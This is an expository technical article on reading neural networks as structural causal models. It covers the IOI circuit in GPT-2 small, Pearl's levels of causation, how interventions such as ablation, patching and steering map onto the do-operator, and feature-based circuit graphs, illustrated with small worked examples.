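# Structural causal models and the do-calculus applied to neural network circuits

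## Background: circuits, causal models and a small example

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of a system in which a fixed function computes each variable from other variables. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework for fields such as medicine and economics, where researchers can't see the functions directly and must infer causes from partial data. A trained neural network is also such a system, but anyone with its weights can read every function exactly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, have adopted Pearl's vocabulary. They overwrite an internal value, run the rest of the network, and call the change in the output the causal effect of that value.

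*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the first hints of this approach to 2017 and 2018. It dates the approach's wider popularity to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues published a method for scoring the causal importance of single neurons and attention heads. Pearl's framework also includes the do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effect of an intervention from data collected without intervening.

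### The transformer

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The usual architecture is the transformer. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Every layer then adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

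z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention and m is the output of its MLP.

Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, applies a linear map to the average, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when its weight on that token is large. Heads have no access to later positions, so information flows only from left to right. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network with one hidden layer that processes each position separately.

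Normalisation steps rescale the stream before it enters the attention and the MLP, and once more at the end. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned gains. The older GPT-2 models also subtract the mean. A final matrix turns the normalised stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as likely as the other. Each layer only adds to the stream, so without the last rescaling the logits would be a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs. They are not, because the divisor in that rescaling depends on all the contributions at once.

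### Circuits and the indirect object task

A computation graph can represent a network's forward pass, with components as nodes and the flow of values between them as edges. A component is any part that the researcher treats as one variable, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer or a learned feature. A circuit is a subgraph that the researcher claims produces a given behaviour.

The standard case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO), rather than "John", the subject (S). Across 100,000 such prompts generated from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the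 subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The task is still used as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two figures need not conflict, because the 99.3% measures only how often the right name beat the wrong one.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out roughly this procedure.

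| Class of head | Number | Position where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The token after the first "John" | Records there that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Signals the repetition by another route, through the record left by the previous-token heads |
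| S-inhibition | 4 | The last token | Attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last token | Attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last token | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last token | Moves the name when an experimenter disables the name movers |

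Some of the evidence for these roles comes from examining individual heads. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, they intervened on all four, replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the order of the first two names, the identity of the repeated name, or both. Inverting both moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" now exceeded the logit for "Mary" by nearly as much as it had fallen short before. The formula 2.31·P + 0.99·T approximates the results of all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the original difference. P is 1 for the original order and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 for the original repeated name, 0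 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The heads thus pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, which name it was.

To measure how much of the behaviour the 26 heads account for, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other attention heads, which means they replaced each head's output with an uninformative value, in this case its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Circuit faithfulness is how well a behaviour survives this kind of ablation. However, they left the MLPs intact, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads contribute when the MLPs are working.

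### Structural causal models

To say what such experiments establish, one needs an exact notion of cause. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as a tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes.
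- F is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable. This function, the variable's structural equation, computes its value from certain other variables, its parents.
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

All the randomness comes from P(U). Once the exogenous variables have values, the functions determine all the other variables, as long as no variable depends on itself through a loop. The graph of an SCM has a node for each variable and an arrow to it from each of its parents.

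Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a game with two fair dice. The dice U1 and U2 are exogenous, and the players see only their sum, X := U1 + U2, and their difference, Y := U1 − U2. (The sign := means the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse.) The graph has arrows from both dice to X and to Y, but none between X and Y. The chance that Y = 0 is 1/6, since 6 of the 36 possible rolls are doubles. But a player who sees X = 2 knows that both dice show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

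Now suppose someone rigs the display so that the sum reads 2 whatever the dice show. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = 2). *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines the do-operator as replacing the function for X with the constant 2 and leaving every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. Y still gets its value from the dice and every roll still counts, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6, the same as without the intervention. Conditioning on X = 2 instead leaves the model unchanged and keeps only the rolls that sum to 2. The two answers differ because X and Y share causes. Shared causes can also make two activations in a network move together without either affecting the other.

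### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues match with seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns what the value of X indicates about Y, written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens to Y when someone sets X, written P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual concerns a case that has already occurred, with its own values of X and Y, and what Y would have been in that case if X had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all SCMs, complete data at one level are not enough to answer every question at the next.

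Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from the activations at one layer, this is association. It supports only the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, since something in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, this is intervention. It supports a claim about the prompts the researcher tried, but not the claim that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes one prompt that got past the model's safeguards and asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it.

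Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for raw activations. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, change one activation the second time, and read off the counterfactual logits, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has the functions of an SCM can compute the answer to any causal question directly. The objection is more convincing for concepts, because rerunning the prompt shows how a vector affects the output but not whether it represents refusal, harm, or something people have no word for.

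### What the causal reading of a network claims

McGrath and colleagues describe transformers as SCMs. The prompt supplies the exogenous variables, the activations and logits are the endogenous variables, and the layers supply the structural equations. Overwriting an activation is a do-operation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats plain multi-layer perceptrons in the same way, with the weights, biases and activation function determining each equation.

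Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, because we have its weights and can compute every activation. But those facts give a human reader almost no understanding of why the model does what it does. A circuit is an attempt at a smaller causal account of the model, and the hard part is to say when that account is true of the whole model.

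Treating a network as an SCM does not imply that it has learned how causes work in the world. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet it is an SCM just as much as GPT-2 is. McGrath and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that networks form causal models of their training data. Using networks to estimate causal effects in outside data, such as the effect of a drug on recovery, is a separate project. Xia and colleagues pursue it by building SCMs whose functions are neural networks and training them on data from another system. They prove that even a perfect fit to observational data does not in general make such a model right about interventions.

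### The running example

A very small network is enough to bring out most of the difficulties in causal claims about circuits. Its input X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two units copy the input, A := X and B := X, much as two attention heads might carry the same name to the end of a sentence. An output unit Y combines them, in one of two ways:

- In the "both needed" version, Y := ReLU(A + B − 1), where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise.
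- In the "either suffices" version, Y := min(1, A + B).

The second formula equals 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), so both versions are networks of standard units. Wang and colleagues discuss a close variant of the "either suffices" version, in which two identical circuits run in parallel and an OR operation combines their results. As SCMs, the two versions have the same graph, with the exogenous variable X, the endogenous variables A, B and Y, and arrows from X to A and B and from A and B to Y. They differ only in the structural equation for Y.

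Without an intervention, the two versions behave identically. When X = 0, A and B are both 0, and so is Y. When X = 1, A and B are both 1, and Y is ReLU(1) = 1 in the "both needed" version and min(1, 2) = 1 in the "either suffices" version. The intervention do(A = 0) replaces the equation A := X with A := 0 and leaves B := X unchanged.

| Run | Y if both are needed | Y if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
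| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, do(A = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, do(A = 0) | 0 | 1 |

The versions are indistinguishable at the level of association. A is 0 only when X is 0, so P(Y = 1 | A = 0) is 0 in both. They differ at the level of intervention, where P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) is 0 in the "both needed" version and 1/2 in the "either suffices" version. The counterfactual answers differ more. In the run where X and Y were both 1, Y would have been 0 had A been 0 if both units are needed, but would still have been 1 if either suffices. Observing the network on its two inputs cannot reveal this difference, because the two equations for Y disagree only when one of A and B is 0 and the other is 1, and neither input produces that combination.

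## Reading a network as a causal graph: which variables and which edges

The running example is easy to draw as a causal graph because it has only three named units. A transformer is a long series of matrix operations, and its code doesn't specify which quantities to treat as variables. To turn it into an SCM, the researcher follows a few standard steps and then makes several choices.

### Translating a network into an SCM

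A neural network can be read as a structural causal model (SCM). Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call this basic idea trivial and credit it to Kocaoglu and colleagues (2017). They prove that every feedforward network has a corresponding SCM with its neurons as endogenous variables. Geiger and colleagues were analysing trained networks through causal models by 2021, and McGrath and colleagues summarised the idea in 2023 as "the compute graph is the causal graph". In this causal model, the prompt is exogenous, the logits and whichever activations the researcher wants to study are endogenous, and the layers supply the structural equations, with the weights as constants.

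The remaining part of the SCM is P(U), the distribution from which the researcher draws prompts, and the network doesn't determine it. In the IOI study, the prompts came from 15 templates filled in with names, so an average effect measured there is an average over those prompts. Changing P(U) can change the result of an intervention even if the network stays the same. In the "either suffices" version of the running example, P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) is 1/2 because X is 1 half the time. If X were 1 in 90% of cases, it would be 0.9.

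Papers differ slightly in how they treat the input. McGrath and colleagues treat it as exogenous. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want to intervene on single input neurons, so they make these endogenous and add exogenous variables that cause them, such as whatever produced an image's pixels. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability and give each input variable a constant value, which the researcher overwrites to run the model on a particular input. All three treatments give the same result for an intervention inside the network on a given prompt.

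Chattopadhyay and colleagues also prove that one can remove the hidden neurons by substituting their equations into those of the output. In the running example, this gives Y := ReLU(2X − 1) for the "both needed" version and Y := min(1, 2X) for the "either suffices" version. These agree at X = 0 and X = 1, the only values X takes. The reduced models are correct SCMs of the two networks, but they no longer distinguish between them.

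### Text that the model writes itself

When a model generates text, a program samples each new token from the predicted probabilities and adds it to the input, so the output of one step becomes an input to the next. A graph with a single copy of the network would then contain a loop, and SCMs with loops don't always determine a unique distribution. Chattopadhyay and colleagues face the same problem in recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves, and solve it by unrolling the network over time. The unrolled graph has one copy of the network for each step, and arrows between copies run only from earlier steps to later ones.

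The causal model must also include the random draws used to sample tokens. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat them as exogenous noise. At each step, the program draws an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the highest sum of logit and noise. This procedure, called the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The whole text is then a deterministic function of the prompt and the noise.

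Once the noise is written out, a researcher can ask what a particular text would have been under a different model or prompt by keeping the noise, making the change, and generating again. If the noise wasn't recorded, Ravfogel and colleagues sample it from the values that would have produced the observed text. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, they found that common interventions had considerable side effects. For example, interventions aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions. Their SCM includes the weights as endogenous variables, so editing a weight is also an intervention.

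However, the answer depends on how the sampling works. Suppose the probabilities of "Mary", "John" and "Anna" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the program draws "John", and an intervention then lowers only the logit of "Mary", so that the probabilities become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. With Gumbel noise, the program would still have drawn "John", because "John" already had the highest sum of logit and noise, and the intervention lowered only the sum for "Mary". Another common method draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. The number 0.75 is in the interval for "John" before the intervention (0.5 to 0.8) but in the interval for "Anna" afterwards (0.68 to 1).

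Both samplers have the same probabilities under every intervention on the logits, so we cannot tell which one is in use from sampled text, however much we collect. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gumbel version by its simplicity and long use in models of human choice. Someone who runs the sampler can read the mechanism from the code and store the noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays stored noise to produce versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score. The IOI experiments avoid the problem because they measure logits after a single forward pass.

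### When one variable is a parent of another

Once the variables are fixed, the equations determine the arrows. Geiger and colleagues define a parent by whether it can make a difference. W is a parent of Z if there is some setting r of all the other variables, and two values w and w′ of W, for which Z's equation gives different results:

F_Z(r, w) ≠ F_Z(r, w′).

In the "either suffices" version, A is a parent of Y because, with B held at 0, changing A from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1. With B held at 1, changing A has no effect on Y. One setting is enough for an arrow, even if it never occurs in practice, and here A = 1 with B = 0 occurs on neither input. An arrow in the full graph therefore means only that one component could affect another under some combination of values.

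Whether one variable is a parent, or direct cause, of another also depends on which other variables are in the model. When the model includes A and B, X is not a parent of Y, because Y can't change while A and B stay fixed. If we remove A and B by substitution, X becomes Y's only parent. Both graphs are correct for the variables they include.

### The residual stream as a chain and as a sum

This has large consequences for the residual stream, which researchers draw in two ways. Take a stream that carries a single number and ignore normalisation. The token embedding is e = 1. An attention block reads it and writes a := 2e, and an MLP then reads the stream and writes m. One can treat the state of the stream after each block as a variable of its own, which gives a chain:

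- r0 := e = 1
- a := 2·r0 = 2
- r1 := r0 + a = 3
- m := ReLU(r1 − 2) = 1
- r2 := r1 + m = 4

Or one can leave out the states and write every equation in terms of what the earlier blocks wrote:

- a := 2e = 2
- m := ReLU(e + a − 2) = 1
- y := e + a + m = 4

In the chain, a has one outgoing arrow, to r1. It isn't a parent of m, because m can't change while r1 stays fixed. In the sum, a is a parent of both m and the output y. In both graphs, do(a = 0) reduces the output to 1, but the graphs allow different interventions. In the chain, one can set r1 to 0, which removes both the embedding and the attention's contribution and gives an output of 0. In the sum, one can remove a from the MLP's input but keep its arrow to the output, which gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The chain has no arrow that corresponds to this edge intervention.

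In a model with two layers, each an attention block followed by an MLP, the chain has 13 edges at one token position. Each of the four blocks needs three (from the old state to the block, from the block to the new state, and from the old state to the new one), and the output needs one. In the sum, the parents of each block are the embedding and all earlier blocks, so the first attention block has one parent, the first MLP two, the second attention block three, the second MLP four and the output five, for a total of 15 edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also counts 15 edges for its two-layer model. The total rises to 23 when it gives the query and key computations their own nodes and follows each term that passes through the attention separately.

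The difference in the number of arrows grows with depth. For n blocks, the chain has 3n + 1 arrows and the sum has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, so its chain has 73 arrows and its sum has 325.

Circuit research mostly treats the residual stream as a sum of component outputs, which allows direct arrows between components. The claim that S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers needs such an arrow from one head to another, possibly several layers later. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) justifies these arrows on the grounds that blocks add their outputs to a shared stream, so any component can influence any later one. A graph that treats the stream as a chain of states has only arrows into and out of the stream. It is better suited to studying how much information about the prompt has reached a given layer and position, since everything that earlier layers computed at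 that position has to pass through one node.

### How large a variable should be

The counts above treat a whole attention layer as one variable. Most circuit studies split it into heads, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the standard wiring. Each head and each MLP receives edges from every component in earlier layers. Each MLP also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. For GPT-2 small, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in such a graph. Of these, 28,512 run between heads, because each pair of heads in different layers has separate edges for the query, key and value.

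Most of these edges may have very little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested the 28,512 candidate edges between heads and found that 1,051 (3.7%) were statistically detectable at a false discovery rate of 5%. The other edges may still exist, since a weak effect can fail a significance test and still satisfy the definition of a parent.

Heads are only one option. Mueller and colleagues compare the units that researchers have used:

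| Unit treated as one variable | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or MLP | There are few, so even slow methods can test them all | It carries many kinds of information, so an effect explains little |
| Attention head | It is easy to list and moves information between positions | Its output is a vector, and most heads have several functions |
| Neuron | It is a single number and belongs to the network as built | Most neurons respond to several unrelated things |
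| Group of neurons | It can capture what several neurons encode together | n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, and a concept may match none of them |
| Learned direction or subspace | It can match a concept spread over many neurons | There are infinitely many, and finding one requires extra parameters |

McGrath and colleagues call the correct unit of analysis unclear. They intervened on whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse.

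A head runs at every token position in the prompt with the same weights, and the researcher can treat these runs as one variable or as many. Wang and colleagues' account of IOI depends on treating them separately, because its induction heads matter at the second "John" and its name movers at the last token. Automated methods for finding circuits have usually merged the runs.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show two ways in which merging positions can misrank edges. If an edge has an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another, the effects sum to zero and the edge looks unimportant. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On IOI in GPT-2 small, each problem changed about 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with about 4% when they changed only the sample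 of prompts. On a task about ordering years, circuits that kept positions separate were about as faithful as those that merged them, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

The graph to search also becomes much larger. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one version of the IOI prompts, and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

Even a published circuit can leave open exactly which edges it contains. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested an algorithm against an existing circuit for the year task, called Greater-Than, and first had to turn that circuit into a list of edges. The paper included connections between MLPs in the same group but not between heads in the same group. The original circuit also had all earlier layers feeding the queries of certain heads. Together, those edges would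 have made up more than half the graph, so the paper kept only the ones from early MLPs. The resulting list had 262 edges, and an algorithm's score against it depends partly on these decisions.

### Graphs over learned features

Neurons are poor variables if the network stores concepts as directions that cut across them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from a component's activations. It writes an activation vector x as

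x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where the v's are fixed directions called features, the f's say how active each feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features miss. Training pushes most of the f's to zero on any given input.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the feature activations fᵢ and the errors ε as the nodes of a causal graph, with a separate node for each token position. Suppose a two-neuron activation is f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + b + ε, where v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. If f₁ = 1, f₂ = 2 and ε = (0.1, −0.1) on some input, the activation is (2.3, 1.5). Setting f₂ to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged gives (1.1, −0.1), so intervening on one feature changes both neurons. Because the sum includes the error, the rewritten network computes exactly what the original does when nobody intervenes, rather than an approximation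 of it.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In Pythia-70M, 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 nodes and about 50,000 neurons.

These comparisons somewhat favor the features. An error node is a whole vector with no interpretation, and Marks and colleagues say it can't fairly be compared with a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, since early components mostly process specific words and the test sentences used different words. The Pythia circuit they interpreted by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness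 of only 0.21. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the opposing case for neurons in its title.

Attribution graphs depart further from the original network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using sparsely active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

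A 50% match is too low for explaining individual outputs, so for each prompt they build a local version of the replacement. They add back the errors and freeze two things at the values they had on that prompt, namely the attention patterns (the weights with which each head averages over positions) and the divisors in the normalisation steps. On that prompt the local version gives exactly the original's output. The nodes of its graph are active features, token embeddings, errors and output logits. With so much frozen, the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear, and the edge from s to t has the value

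A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

the activation of s times a fixed weight. If a feature has edges of 1 and −0.4 coming in, its input is 0.6, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Even short prompts can give millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

Causal claims read off such a graph are primarily claims about the replacement model. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and copies a value of 2 from it, passing on 1.8, and that switching off an earlier feature would halve the value and reduce the weight to 0.2. With the weight frozen, the graph predicts 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the original network would pass on 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues give a case where this may matter. The prompt contains "National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its acronym, which the 18-layer model completes with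 "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

They therefore test the graphs on the original model by pushing its activations along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. This test is needed to connect the graph to the original network, because matching outputs on one prompt don't guarantee matching mechanisms. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to also explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between features.

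### One network, many causal models

Getting a network's outputs right is not enough to single out one causal model of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that any network h has a trivial causal model with a single variable, v₁ := h(U), which gets every output right but explains nothing. At the other extreme is a model with one variable per neuron and only simple operations between them. Between these extremes, using more variables allows each equation to be simpler.

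A circuit can be defined as a causal model that reproduces the network's outputs on a task. This definition doesn't require the smallest such model, because finding it is computationally intractable. There are therefore always many circuits, since adding a variable that doesn't affect the output gives a new one. A change of basis, which re-expresses a variable in new coordinates and adjusts the equations to match, also gives a new circuit.

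Both happen at once if we describe the running example by the sum S := A + B and the difference D := A − B, which leaves the network and its outputs unchanged. Since A and B both copy X, S is 2X and D is always 0. The output is Y := ReLU(S − 1) in the "both needed" version and Y := min(1, S) in the "either suffices" version, so D has no effect on Y.

The causal claims change with the choice of variables. Take the "either suffices" version with X = 1. If the variables are A and B, neither unit is necessary, since setting either one to 0 leaves Y at 1. If the variable is S, there is a single cause, and setting it to 0 makes Y 0. A researcher who reports that the behaviour has a backup and one who reports that it depends on a single variable can both be right about this network, as long as they say which variables they mean.

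## What a do-operation means for a component

A researcher can test whether a behaviour depends on an attention head by setting the head's output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt, or by adding a vector to it. Researchers have written all of these interventions with Pearl's do-operator, but they change the structural causal model in different ways and can give different answers about the same head.

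### Hard, soft and general interventions

Geiger and colleagues sort interventions by what takes the place of the structural equation. Take unit A in the running example, whose equation is A := X:

- A hard intervention puts a constant in its place. For example, do(A = 0) gives A := 0.
- A soft intervention puts another function in its place, such as A := 1 − X.
- An interventional, the most general kind, is a rule that turns the old equation into a new one. The rule "subtract the old result from one" gives A := 1 − F_A, where F_A is whatever equation A had before.

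Every hard intervention is also a soft one, because a constant is a function, and every soft intervention is also an interventional, because an interventional's rule does not have to use the old equation. The soft intervention and the interventional above produce the same model when applied to the untouched network. But if an earlier intervention has set A to 0, the soft intervention gives A := 1 − X and the interventional gives A := 1.

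A hard intervention cuts every arrow into the variable. The other kinds can leave arrows in place, so the component still responds to the prompt, but differently. For example, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reports that Singh and colleagues (2024) set an attention pattern to copy from the previous token. The head's output still depends on the prompt, so the intervention is soft for that output.

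### The methods in use

In the table below, M is a component, M(x) is its activation on prompt x, and F_M is its original equation.

| Method | New equation for M | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M := 0 | Hard |
| Mean ablation | M := the average of M(x′) over a set of inputs | Hard |
| Resample ablation | M := M(x′), with x′ drawn at random | Hard, with a random constant |
| Optimal ablation | M := m*, the constant that damages the output least | Hard |
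| Activation patching | M := M(x′), with x′ chosen as a contrast to x | Hard |
| Adding noise | M := F_M + ε, with ε random | General |
| Steering | M := F_M + αv, with v a fixed vector and α a strength | General |
| Overwriting a subspace | M := F_M − P·F_M + P·M(x′), with P the projection onto the subspace | General |

Patching is a hard intervention for any given pair of inputs because M(x′) is a fixed vector. If each prompt x in a dataset has its own contrast prompt, the replacement varies with x, so a single equation covering all the prompts would be a soft intervention.

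*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial if it isn't. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, while adding noise and patching from a matched prompt are partial. In the indirect object task, the matched prompt differs only in its names, so the patched activation may still carry useful information about the sentence.

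Steering doesn't fix M at any value. Joshi and colleagues write do(v = v′) for edits that set a target to a given value and use a separate symbol for steering, scaling and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning edits the weights, so it can change many equations at once.

Overwriting a subspace fixes the activation's coordinates within that subspace and leaves the coordinates at right angles to it unchanged. Suppose a component has two neurons with activation (2, 1), and the subspace is the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. On another prompt the activation is (0, 5), with a coordinate of 4. Copying this coordinate into the first activation moves it by 2 along u, to (3.2, 2.6). Both neurons have changed, but the coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1. Geiger and colleagues define this operation as converting the activation to new coordinates,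 patching some of them, and converting back.

### When an edit behaves like setting a variable

Hard interventions on different variables can be applied in any order. For example, do(A = 0) followed by do(B = 1) gives the same model as the reverse. When two hard interventions target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one, so do(A = 0) followed by do(A = 1) leaves A := 1. Any sequence of hard interventions therefore reduces to a list of the last value assigned to each variable they target.

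Geiger and colleagues call a set of operations an intervention algebra if it combines in the same way as hard interventions on some set of variables. They prove that two properties are enough to build one: a later setting of the same thing overrides an earlier one, and settings of different things can be made in either order. Soft interventions on single variables qualify, because a new function overrides the old one just as a constant does. Some interventionals also qualify, such as a rule that fixes one digit of a whole number, changing 472 to 432 by setting the tens digit to 3. The rule uses the old number to keep the other digits, but setting the tens digit again overrides the first setting, and the tens and units can be set in either order. The digits therefore behave as separate variables, even though the original model has only the whole number.

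An interventional doesn't always override an earlier one on the same variable. For example, the rule that gives A := 1 − F_A restores the original equation when applied a second time.

Steering fails in a similar way. Adding 2u to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.2, 2.6), the same result as overwriting the coordinate with 4. But adding 2u again gives (4.4, 4.2), whereas overwriting the coordinate with 4 again changes nothing. If the coordinate is 2 on one prompt and −1 on another, steering moves them to 4 and 1, while overwriting moves both to 4. A steering experiment therefore measures the effect of raising the coordinate by a certain amount while the prompt still influences its value.

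Overwriting can also fail when directions aren't at right angles. For example, if an activation starts at (0, 0), setting its coordinate along (1, 0) to 1 gives (1, 0). Then setting its coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) to 1 gives (1.24, 0.32), which changes the first coordinate from 1 to 1.24. The opposite order gives (1, 0.8). Because the result depends on the order, the two edits don't act as settings of two separate variables. A researcher can avoid this by writing the activation as c₁·(1, 0) + c₂·(0.6, 0.8) and setting c₁ and c₂ to 1, which gives (1.6, 0.8) in either order.

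Joshi and colleagues argue that successful steering with a direction shows only that the direction gives some control over behaviour, not that it is the model's variable for a concept. The vector may mix several concepts or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They ask for further evidence, including that interventions on the direction combine properly with the model's other computations.

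### Why patching uses two inputs

Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation experiment as a simple causal model in which the component's variable has two values, intact and ablated. Such an experiment can show that the network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it or what the component's different values do.

Patching replaces one informative value with another. The researcher runs the network on x′ and records M(x′), then runs it on x, overwrites M with the recorded value, and lets the later layers compute the output. The result is

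Y(x, do(M = M(x′))).

The prompt x determines everything that doesn't depend on M, and x′ determines the value of M. If x and x′ differ in one respect, such as which name occurs twice, the change in the output shows how much of that difference passes through M. Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of the S-inhibition heads in this way.

In the running example, take x = 1 and x′ = 0. The run on 0 gives A = 0. Patching this value into the run on 1 amounts to do(A = 0), which distinguishes the two versions of the network. If x′ were the same as x, the patch would change nothing.

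### Interventional or counterfactual?

Researchers disagree about which of Pearl's levels this quantity belongs to. In the definition that Xia and colleagues use, the counterfactual level consists of joint distributions over outcomes under different interventions. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that an interventional question uses one version of the model, while a counterfactual question can combine several. For example, asking how likely patients who died untreated would have been to recover with treatment requires the original model to account for the deaths and the model with treatment to account for the recoveries.

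By this definition, patching looks counterfactual, since M takes its value under x′ and Y takes its value under x. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) classifies quantities of the same form as counterfactual. In its example, exercise affects heart disease partly by improving cholesterol. The direct effect of exercise depends on a person's risk of heart disease if they exercised but had the cholesterol level they would have had without exercising.

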